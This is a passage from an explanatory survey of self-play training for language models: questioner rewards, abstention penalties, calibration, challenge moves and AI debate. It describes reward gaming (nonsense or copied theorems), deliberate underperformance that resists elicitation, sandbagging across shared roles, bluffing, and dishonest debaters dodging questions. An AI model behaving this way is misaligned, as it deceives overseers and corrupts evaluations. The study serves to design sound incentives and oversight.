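The Lean compiler gives the Guide some protection that this evaluator lacked. A theorem that the Guide overrates earns no reward unless the answerer also proves it at least once, so a questioner can't earn reward with nonsense, though it still can with theorems that are true but pointless. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a Guide that learns, and suggest training it to prefer theorems that soon led to a solved target.

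### What longer runs would have to show

The length of a run affects which exploits appear. Yu and colleagues trained their questioner for 50 steps, and Li and colleagues for 25. Bailey and colleagues went through their targets more than 230 times, and the unguided questioner's collapse became clear only after about 4 million attempted proofs. A study that stopped at a quarter of that length could have missed the collapse.

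A longer test of the Guide would need to use actual counts instead of projections, by running the guided and unguided versions several times each, with equal compute, until both stop solving new targets. If tangled theorems really waste the answerer's practice, the 1.6-point gap should widen after the collapse. If the gap stays the same, the "or" conclusions are mostly harmless, though ugly.

The Guide's instructions would also have to be final before the run begins, and preferably be written for a subject where nobody has yet seen how questioners cheat. People would then need to check samples from late in the run for flaws the instructions don't mention. A Guide score that holds steady while the answerer stops solving new targets would be the clearest sign of gaming.

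Finally, the answerer should be tested on theorems outside the training set. Bailey and colleagues count a target as solved if any attempt in any round succeeds, which suits their goal of solving a fixed list. But this measure can't show whether the answerer has become better at mathematics or only at proving those 3,323 theorems.

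## Should the questioner be paid for difficulty or for what the answerer learns?

In the Lean experiments, a questioner that never saw the target theorems wrote many valid, difficult ones, but practising on them did not improve the answerer on its targets. The solve rate doesn't measure how much the answerer learns from a question. Suppose the answerer solves each of two questions in four of eight attempts. One asks for the product of two seven-digit numbers, and the other needs a way of rearranging an equation that turns up in hundreds of other problems. The *Absolute Zero* rule gives the questioner 0.5 for each, although practising on the second is likely to teach the answerer far more.

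Several research groups have therefore tried to reward the questioner for what the answerer learns. This requires a set of reference problems on which to measure the answerer's progress.

### Training a copy to measure the gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure the learning directly. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, a questioner (they call it the teacher) and an answerer (the student). The reference problems are competition maths problems that the model failed in all 128 of its attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning has almost no successes to build on. Each round has four steps:

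1. The questioner writes four sets of 64 questions, with a committed answer to each. It never sees the reference problems.
2. A copy of the answerer trains on one set for ten short steps and then attempts 64 of the reference problems.
3. Every question in the set earns the copy's accuracy minus the answerer's accuracy before training.
4. The next copy starts again from the original answerer.

If the answerer solves one of the 64 problems before training and its copy solves three afterwards, the reward is 2/64, or about 0.03. To reduce the effect of luck, Sundaram and colleagues train four copies on each set and average the results. Once the recent average reward passes 0.01, a trained copy replaces the answerer, and the questioner has to find something new to teach. A secret-number question earns no reward except by chance, since practice at guessing doesn't help with competition maths.

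Answerers trained only on the hard problems from MATH, a standard test, solved 9.6 per cent of the held-out ones at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the questions that SOAR had found raised this by 9.3 points, while four times as many practice attempts on the hard problems alone raised it by 2.8. Sundaram and colleagues also trained three questioners on the *Absolute Zero* rule, which rewards difficulty. Their questions helped less on average than SOAR's, and one of the three produced almost no progress on any test set. These questioners also became repetitive: a batch of 128 of their questions contained an estimated 10.8 distinct ideas, compared with 34.9 for the untrained questioner and 32.0 and 34.7 for questioners trained with SOAR.

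The questioner had much of its ability to write useful questions before training. Some answerers did just as well with an untrained questioner's questions, and training with SOAR mainly made good results more reliable.

Rewarding questioners for what the answerer learns did not produce sound questions either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 63 per cent of SOAR's best questions well-posed and only 32.8 per cent of their answers fully correct. Questioners trained on difficulty gave correct answers 55 per cent of the time, but their questions taught less. A stalled answerer may benefit from working on relevant material even when the marking is wrong. But such a questioner would be of little use for ranking models or for oversight, where committing to a wrong answer does real damage.

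The method also needs a lot of compute. One run took 32 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) between 48 and 60 hours, or 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a small model. Each update of the questioner needs 16 training runs and produces at most four different rewards, so a useless question in a good set gets the same reward as the best one.

### Replacing the training run with a gradient

*CompassPlay* estimates the same gain without training a copy. The estimate rests on a piece of calculus that takes only a few steps.

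A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss on a problem is a number that falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The entries of the gradient are r₁, r₂, … for the average loss on the reference problems and g₁, g₂, … for the loss on one new question.

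A training step on the new question moves each parameter a little way against its gradient, so parameter 1 changes by −ηg₁, where η is a small step size. The reference loss changes by roughly the rate r₁ times that amount, or −ηg₁r₁. Adding up the effects of all the parameters, the reference loss falls by about

η × (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients. It is large when the new question and the reference problems push the parameters in the same direction, zero when the pushes are unrelated, and negative when they conflict. The estimate ignores terms in η², so it is accurate only for small steps.

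Suppose a model had just two parameters, a reference gradient of (3, 4) and a step size of 0.01:

| New question's gradient | Inner product | Fall in reference loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −5 | −0.05 (a rise) | −1 |
| (6, 0) | 18 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

The questioner's reward is the cosine, the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients. This departs from the derivation, by which the question in the last row should help most, but it earns less than the one in the first. Without the division, a questioner could raise its reward by writing questions with large gradients, however poorly they line up. In one run with each reward, the cosine finished 2.3 points ahead of the inner product on coding and 3.0 ahead on maths, although the inner product had led on maths for most of the run.

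The calculation also differs from how the answerer is trained. It uses the gradient of the loss on one verified solution, while the answerer learns by reinforcement from its own attempts. Using gradients of the reinforcement objective on both sides gave worse results for the same computing time, and a full run took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93.

Difficulty still acts as a gate, because the questioner earns the cosine only if some, but not all, of the answerer's eight attempts succeed.

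### What the gradient reward gained

The coding experiment repeats the *Absolute Zero* set-up with the same 7-billion-parameter model and changes only the questioner's reward. The reference set is 32 maths problems with worked solutions, which the questioner never sees. The scores are averages over the last quarter of training:

| Training | Three coding tests | Five maths tests | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
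| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | |
| Answerer only | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| Gradient reward | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

The gradient reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths, and it scored higher on all eight tests. The coding gain is smaller but more reliable, because it is about twice the variation between repeated runs. The maths score under the gradient reward varied by 2.9 points, more than the gain itself.

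The difficulty reward had added little to training only the answerer, and nothing on maths. Compared with answerer-only training, the gradient reward gained 3.4 points on coding and 2.3 on maths. (That baseline is a single run, and since one model plays both roles, the questioner changes even when only the answerer trains.)

Some of the gradient reward's advantage comes from extra computing, because calculating the gradients makes each step about a third slower. After 60 GPU-hours, the two rewards were nearly level. The gradient reward scored 57.2 on coding and 47.1 on maths, and the difficulty reward scored 57.4 and 46.9. At 69 GPU-hours, the gradient reward led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on maths. The difficulty run stopped soon after, so the experiment can't show whether it would have caught up if given another 24 hours.

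The gradient reward also relied on 32 human-written maths problems with correct solutions, whereas the difficulty reward used no such reference data. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gain came from measuring learning and how much from steering the questioner towards the subject of the tests.

*CompassPlay* also includes a run of SOAR, which used 109 GPU-hours and finished below the untrained model on both sets of tests. The run is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it works, because it lasted 20 rounds, while Sundaram and colleagues used up to 200, and it departed from their recipe in five ways to fit a set-up in which one model plays both roles.

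*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same reward for software repair. A generated task earns the cosine only if its tests run reliably and at least one valid repair exists. After three rounds, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 50.4 per cent of a standard set of real software bugs, up from 42.6. But the questioner also worked from written notes on the answerer's recurring failures, so the gain can't be credited to the reward alone.

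### Copying the reference

For theorem proving, *CompassPlay* adapts the Lean set-up of Bailey and colleagues and keeps its target theorems. The questioner starts from a seed, a target that the answerer has already proved, and the reference gradient comes from the seed's proof. The questioner can therefore see what its reward compares its questions with.

When rewarded for gradient alignment, the questioner learned to copy its seed theorems. By the 75th round, 96 per cent of the theorems eligible for a reward were near-copies, sharing more than 80 per cent of their symbols and words with their seeds. In an earlier round, 77.5 per cent were exact copies apart from the names. A renamed theorem has almost the same proof as the original, so their gradients align almost perfectly, but the answerer learns almost nothing from it. Under the difficulty reward, copies fell below 1 per cent by round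 40. Sundaram and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in early trials, where a questioner that received sample questions often repeated them.

The repair multiplies the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the overlap between the new theorem and its seed, measured as the number of distinct words and symbols that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 earns 0.095, while a looser relative with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.3. With this factor, copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from round 60 to round 150. Because the factor compares wording, it may miss some reworded copies. In round 40, 1.5 per cent of theorems counted as copies by raw wording, but 4.5 per cent were near-copies once the names had been standardised.

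The repaired reward solved as many targets in 93 rounds as the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours (2,787 instead of 4,652). That figure overstates its advantage, because by round 150 the repaired reward had solved 2,031 targets and the difficulty reward 2,010. New solutions were arriving so slowly by then that a lead of about 20 theorems corresponded to 57 rounds. Each method ran only once, so the difference could easily be luck.

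The ablations are consistent with this. Over rounds 15 to 115, the gradient reward with the novelty factor averaged 13.6 more solved targets than the difficulty reward. Without the factor, it averaged 3.1 more, even though most of the questioner's theorems were copies. If a questioner that mostly copies can do as well as one trained on difficulty, the choice of questioner reward can't have mattered much in these runs. The reference may be part of the problem, since it points towards a theorem the answerer can already prove.

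Rewarding novelty alone was worse than rewarding difficulty, by 7.9 targets. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses novelty to weight the existing *R-Zero* reward. It fits a small language model to one round's questions and answers, then measures how badly the model predicts the next round's. Questions that the model predicts no worse than the old average stop affecting the questioner's training. In a 15-round run of the original *R-Zero*, this measure of new material reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a lasting decline began in round 9. The measure is therefore a promising signal for when to stop, but a weaker guide to what to ask, because nonsense is also hard to predict.

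### Leaving the questioner untrained

If the questioner's reward makes so little difference, it may be simpler not to train the questioner. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) trains only the answerer and uses a frozen model to write 2,000 questions per round and propose revisions of each. The answerer attempts every revision, and the *R-Zero* formula scores the revision by how evenly the answers split. A revision that scores at least as high as the old question always replaces it, and one that scores lower sometimes does. One accepted revision changed a routine remainder calculation into a search for the smallest power that leaves a remainder of 1, which raised the score from 0 to 0.89.

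After three rounds, the average scores on seven maths tests were:

| Model | Before training | Frozen questioner, no revisions | Frozen questioner, revisions | *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

The version with revisions took 52 to 61 per cent less time than *R-Zero*. The more striking result is that the frozen questioner, even without revisions, beat *R-Zero* on the smallest model and came within about a point of it on the other two. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Huang and colleagues, in which training the questioner accounted for a good part of the gain. In their own runs, Qwen3-4B reached 49.1 on seven maths tests, higher than any score for that model in this table, so the rerun may understate *R-Zero*'s performance.

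The averages are also fragile, because the 30-question 2024 AIME counts as much as far larger tests. When Deng and colleagues let Claude Haiku 4.5 write and revise the questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose by two points. Four more correct answers on the AIME account for nearly all of that net gain.

A frozen questioner can't learn to exploit its reward, but the selection still favours questions that split the answerer's votes, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be ambiguous or ill-posed. The test was also short, at three rounds. In the long Lean run of Bailey and colleagues, a frozen questioner eventually stopped producing useful practice. Revising questions to suit the current answerer may delay that, but nobody has yet tried it in a comparably long run.

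### Paying for the effect of a hint

*G-Zero* needs no reference problems and no checker, so it can cover writing and advice. The questioner writes a question with a hint, and the answerer first replies without the hint. The method then takes that reply word by word and asks how probable the answerer would have found each word with the hint and without it. The questioner's reward, before penalties for long hints and repetition, is the average of

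log(probability without the hint) − log(probability with the hint)

If a word had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.05 with it, that word contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The questioner gets little reward for an easy question, because the hint only repeats what the answerer knew, or for a useless hint, because it changes nothing. The answerer then trains to prefer the reply it gives with the hint over the one it gave without. The two players' interests are not opposed, because the questioner is rewarded for supplying something the answerer lacks. That reward falls as the answerer learns to do without the hint.

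However, the reward measures how far the reply moves, not whether it improves. Suppose the question is "What number from 1 to 1,000 am I thinking of?" and the hint is "It is 637". If the answerer first guessed 412, that guess becomes almost impossible once it has the hint, so asking about a secret number earns a very high reward. A confidently stated false hint would also produce a very high reward.

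*G-Zero* partly guards against this by training the answerer only on the half of the pairs with the smaller shifts, in part because large shifts are more likely to come from hints that give the answer away. But the questioner still gets a higher reward for larger shifts. The filter's effect is small. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0 before training, 35.0 after training with the filter, 34.7 without it, and 34.0 when trained on the larger shifts instead. After two rounds the filtered version reached 35.4, while *R-Zero* fell to 32.6, though *R-Zero* still did better on competition maths.

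Tutoring programs face the same choice between teaching and telling. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains models to tutor a simulated pupil in maths, concludes that a reward for learning can favour either, depending on how the designers measure learning. SOAR tests what the answerer can do alone on problems it hasn't practised, which guards against telling much better than measuring the shift that a hint produces.

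### Payments that are not exact opposites

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two players in conflict but changes what counts as a win. The questioner (the Attacker) rewords a given request, harmful or harmless, to provoke the wrong kind of reply. The answerer (the Defender) should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information.

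With exactly opposed payments, the questioner wins whenever the answerer does badly. Its easiest strategy is then to confuse the answerer into producing gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. This is the safety version of the unanswerable question. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the questioner for one specific mistake, a helpful reply to a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one:

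| Request | Reply | Answerer | Questioner, opposed payments | Questioner, new payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Helps | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| Harmful | Deflects | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Harmful | Gibberish | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Harmless | Helps | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Harmless | Deflects | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| Harmless | Gibberish | Loses | Wins | Loses |

(The table simplifies slightly, because the judge compares pairs of replies instead of declaring each one a win or a loss.) The rewards differ only for gibberish, where both players now lose. The *Absolute Zero* rule similarly gives no reward when every attempt fails, but it uses those failures as the sign of a bad question, whereas here the judge reads the reply.

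The new rewards leave another loophole. The judge compares each reply with the original request and never sees the reworded one, which gives the questioner fewer ways to manipulate the judge. But the questioner could then swap a harmless request about cooking for a harmless one about gardening, and the judge would mistake the answerer's help with gardening for a deflection. A separate check decides whether the rewording keeps the original meaning. The questioner always gets a higher reward for a faithful rewording than for an unfaithful one, and the answerer is neither rewarded nor penalized for its reply to an unfaithful one.

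## How should the answerer be paid?

Most of the repairs so far change what the questioner earns. The answerer usually gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. This rule is also flawed, because if "I don't know" also earns nothing, the answerer should always guess. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a 1-in-1,000 chance is better than saying "I don't know".

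Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that giving no credit for "I don't know" is a main reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, grade this way. They compare models to students who bluff in exams. When they asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

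### Fining wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses c, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answerer that is right with probability p then earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). It should therefore answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure if the penalty is 1, and more than 75 per cent sure if the penalty is 3. An answerer that is 60 per cent sure gains 0.2 on average by answering under the smaller penalty and loses 0.6 under the larger one.

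A confidence threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so a 90 per cent threshold needs a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in each question's instructions, as some human exams that penalise wrong answers do. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) bases the penalty on the harm a mistake would do, with 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the answerer should be more than 99 per cent sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for "I don't know" instead. A reward of 0.5 for declining gives the same 75 per cent threshold as a penalty of 3 with no reward for declining.

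The fine also limits what the questioner can gain. In a zero-sum version of the game, an answerer that knows its own chances answers only when it expects to gain, so the questioner can average more than zero on sound questions only against an overconfident answerer. The secret-number question earns nothing because the answerer declines it, but the answerer also declines questions that expose a real knowledge gap if it knows about the gap.

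### When training overshoots

The threshold assumes an answerer that makes its best choice, but training may not produce one. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that starts by answering almost everything and loses points on average. Training makes it answer less often, even on questions it could solve. As answers become rare, the reward has fewer attempts to act on, so the model recovers very slowly. Training often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the effect of this penalty weakens by the same factor as the effect of the reward. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress. In live tests, the models took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions they could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually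 began to recover.

*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" with a penalty of 1. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and refusals, so refusing always scores better within those groups.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to unreliable majority votes, can also cancel the effect of the designer's choice of fine. If one attempt in eight answers and the other seven decline, the lone answer scores √7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the fine, so every fine acts like a fine of 1. Che and colleagues calculate that with a fine of 4.5, which should set the confidence threshold for answering at 82 per cent, training in this situation rewards answering from 50 per cent upwards.

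Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence. The threshold applies only afterwards, when people use the model.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

For the stated confidence, Che and colleagues use the Brier score, which SepaRank also uses. Suppose the answerer's true probability of being right is p and it reports q. It loses (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong, so its average loss is

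p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report q appears only in (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p, so the answerer does best by reporting its true probability.

On a coin flip, p is 0.5 and an honest report loses 0.25. Every careful answerer loses the same amount, so the question gives none of them an advantage over the others. An answerer that claims to be 90 per cent sure loses 0.41 on average.

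The answerer's loss is still not a safe reward for the questioner. The leftover term, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, so a questioner rewarded with this loss would do best against a calibrated answerer by asking about coin flips. Subtracting 0.25 from the reward would make it zero for coin flips and positive only when the answerer gives the wrong answer a probability above 0.5.

The Brier score alone also gives the answerer a reason to give wrong answers. If it can choose its answer, it can say something it knows to be false, report zero confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right loses 0.25. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding a point for a correct answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting p then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the answer most likely to be right earns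 the most. Adding the same point to the logarithmic score, which also rewards honest probabilities, does not fix the problem, because a half-sure answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average and a deliberate mistake earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several linked facts. When rewarded only for correct answers, it got 63.0 per cent right, and its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 37 percentage points on average. With the Brier score added to the reward, it got 62.1 per cent right and the gap fell to 3 points. On six other tests, adding the Brier score reduced the gap from 46 points to 21, so the improvement carried over only in part.

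### Learning to refuse unanswerable questions

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how right-or-wrong rewards affect refusals. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply earned no reward. They then tested the models on questions with no answer.

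Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of a set of human-labelled unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent after. Refusals fell for every model on all three test sets, in some cases by more than 80 per cent.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the point. They had OpenAI's o3-mini create these by altering answerable problems, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague.

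| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | MATH accuracy, ordinary training | MATH accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

The habit of refusing also carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens live, and Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on these rose from 1 to 94 per cent. Accuracy fell more on a set of 40 competition problems, where the four models lost between 3 and 10 points. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of its training. When they made up 50 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent.

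Some of the lost accuracy may come from bad labels. When two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's altered problems, about 13 per cent were not properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing a sound question. The reward also encourages the answerer to look for flaws in a question, but admitting ignorance on a sound question that is too hard still gets no reward.

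### A right to challenge the question

Shi and colleagues knew which questions were unanswerable because they had requested unanswerable questions. In a game, the questioner may not know that its question is flawed, or may benefit from the flaw. If the questioner's committed answer is wrong, a penalty makes matters worse because it falls on an answerer that is confident and right. One solution is to let the answerer challenge the question as unsound, in addition to answering or declining, and have a judge rule on the challenge.

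Suppose the answerer gains 1 for a successful challenge and loses d for a failed one. Challenging has a positive expected reward only if the answerer's chance of winning exceeds d/(1 + d), or 75 per cent when d is 3. The answerer has no reason to challenge a sound question that is too hard, because there is no penalty for declining.

The questioner must lose points when a challenge succeeds. Suppose an unsound question earns it 1 point if nobody catches the flaw and loses it F points if somebody does. If the answerer and judge together catch a share k of unsound questions, asking them loses points on average when F is greater than (1 − k)/k. F must be above 1 if they catch half of the unsound questions and above 4 if they catch one in five. If one model plays both questioner and answerer, F must also be at least as large as the answerer's reward. Otherwise the model could gain points overall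 by writing flawed questions and challenging them itself.

These rewards work only if the judge is right often enough. With d at 3, a judge that upholds 90 per cent of justified challenges gives the answerer 0.6 on average for making one. If the judge upholds only 70 per cent, the answerer loses 0.2 on average, so it does not challenge and flawed questions go unpunished. Raising d deters needless challenges but requires a more reliable judge. The judge must also decide whether anyone could work out the answer, as well as whether the committed answer is right. For example, "What number am I thinking of?" has a correct committed answer, but nobody could work it out.

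Evidence from the answerer can make a challenge easier to check. In one problem that o3-mini altered, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. In the original, the integers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that condition, the board could also have held 27 to 44 with 37 erased. An answerer that submits both solutions proves that the problem has more than one answer, and a program can check the proof, but it is harder to prove that a problem's wording is vague.

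Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study the effect of rewarding a verdict that nobody checks. Their models read short Python functions, half of which contained a bug. The verdict "buggy" earned r if the model gave an input on which the function failed, and "correct" earned b without any check. If the model's evidence succeeds with probability p, the honest verdict on a buggy function earns more on average when pr is greater than b. In seven set-ups, including one that rewarded "I don't know" on school maths, no run with pr greater than b ended with the model bluffing almost every time.

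Rewarding the checked verdict too heavily caused the opposite problem. When pr was three times b, the two code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct functions as correct, although calling a correct function buggy earned nothing. A large reward for successful challenges could similarly teach an answerer to challenge sound questions, even if the penalty means it loses reward each time it does so.

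Some training methods already reward a version of the third move. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for refusing an unanswerable question and 1 if the model also identifies what is missing, and deducts 1 for refusing a solvable question. *SpatialEvo* (2026) trains models on questions about physical space. A geometry program decides whether each question is valid. If a question is invalid, the answerer is rewarded for explaining the flaw, and a language model grades the explanation.

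*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Quest, which is closest to a full game. R-Quest adds the reply "INVALID" to *R-Zero*, whose questions had been getting worse. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5 per cent of *R-Zero*'s questions valid in the first round and 39.5 per cent in the fifth. Of the questions that passed the gate on split votes, only 27.6 per cent were valid.

Before the game, the R-Quest answerer trains on questions that GPT-5.6 Sol has labelled, with a penalty for rejecting valid ones. During the game, it judges each new question nine times. If more than half of the verdicts are "INVALID", the questioner loses up to half a point and the question stays out of training. The answerer gets no reward for these verdicts. It is rewarded for rejecting questions only on a small share of the labelled ones, which are mixed into every round, so it can't increase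 its reward by rejecting questions needlessly.

After ten rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9 on seven maths tests, compared with 46.2 before training and 34.6 for *R-Zero*. GPT-5.6 Sol judged at least 94 per cent of the questions valid from the fourth round on. It also produced the labels, so any flaw it overlooks would be missing from both the labels and the evaluation. R-Quest also penalises repeated types of question, but removing that penalty caused only a mild decline, whereas removing the validity check led to a late collapse.

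The answerer was still an imprecise judge of whether questions were valid. On 297 held-out questions, it caught 86 per cent of the invalid ones by the tenth round, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its success on valid and invalid questions) was only 72.9 per cent, so it must have rejected about 40 per cent of the valid ones. Nine votes may be more reliable than the single reply used in this test, but a questioner facing such a judge could learn to avoid valid questions that look suspicious.

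### When one model plays both roles

If training makes the answerer's replies nearly identical, solve rates cluster at 0 and 1, where difficulty rewards give the questioner nothing. Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained their Lean answerer with CISPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares attempts within a group. The questioner stopped learning, and the answerer solved no more targets than it would have with CISPO alone. This failure doesn't require shared parameters, since the two roles had separate ones. Their usual training rule, which leaves out theorems that the answerer solves most of the time, kept its replies varied. They also suggest a bonus for variety or a penalty for drifting from the original model.

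When the questioner and answerer share parameters, the model has another reason to fail on purpose. *GeoX* (2026) trains one set of parameters on the sum of both players' rewards, and the questioner's reward peaks when the answerer solves a question half the time. Suppose that peak is 1 and the reward falls linearly to 0 when the answerer always or never solves the question. If the model always solves a question, it earns 1 for the answers and nothing for the question. If it deliberately fails half its attempts, it earns 0.5 for the answers and 1 for the question, a total of 1.5. With a peak of only 0.25, failing half the time would earn 0.75, less than always succeeding. Under the plain rule that Lu and colleagues use, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the model gains nothing by failing.

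A reward for declining can create the same incentive within the answerer's role. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a larger reward for "I don't know" on harder questions, up to a full point when every attempted answer is wrong. If an answerer declines seven times out of eight and deliberately answers wrong once, it averages 0.75 with a penalty of 1 for the wrong answer. To average more by always answering, it would have to be right more than seven times in eight.

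Ordinary training makes the two-role trick hard to learn, because a failed attempt gets only its own score and the questioner's reward is applied to the text of the question. To learn it, a model would probably have to understand how the two rewards fit together. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while still doing well on related tasks. They also found that current leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when given enough information about their training. Because Jang and colleagues trained the models to underperform, their experiment shows that underperformance can survive reinforcement learning, but not that question games produce it. Giving the two roles separate parameters, as Sukhbaatar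 and colleagues did in 2017, removes the shared reward that would make the trick worthwhile.

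## Does questioning in a debate expose what a debater does not know?

When the answerer can challenge a question, the game becomes a short argument before a judge. A debate extends that argument over several turns, with each side questioning the other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate so that people could supervise answers too difficult for them to judge alone.

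In the simplest version of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the debater who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### How each reply narrows the dispute

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater says Alaska, the other says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali. The first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply works like a question that the other side has to answer. A debater who changes the subject, say by proposing Hawaii instead, concedes the point and should lose. The judge only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, not compare everything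 about the two places.

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows the narrowing exactly. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). It has to give a count for each half of the range, and its opponent picks the half with the wrong count:

| Range in dispute | Claimed primes | Claimed count in each half | Opponent challenges |
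|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

After four challenges, the judge only has to check that 15 is 3 × 5. Each challenge halves the range, so thirty challenges are enough for about a billion numbers. If the debater had said six and counted correctly, no challenge could have succeeded.

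A judge who can only make quick checks can confirm an answer that comes with a short proof. Irving and colleagues prove that a debate between perfect debaters lets the same judge settle any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. In a small first experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

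Under these rules, a challenge earns a reward only if it leads to something the judge accepts as an error, so asking about a secret is useless. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. The counting example works only because the opponent knows the correct count for every half.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes.

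The early, free-form debates didn't reliably work, partly because the dishonest debater dodged questions. When an opponent asked whether uneven density in an iceberg would change the answer, one debater pretended not to understand and asked a question of its own. The researchers then limited each round to one disputed claim and let the last round decide the debate.

This let the dishonest debater exploit vague wording. To defend the count of seven primes, for example, it could claim that there are five between 0 and 11 and two between 11 and 16. If the opponent disputes one of these counts, the debater lists 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 for the first or 11 and 13 for the second. Each count looks right on its own, and the final round examines only one of them, so it doesn't reveal that 11 was counted twice.

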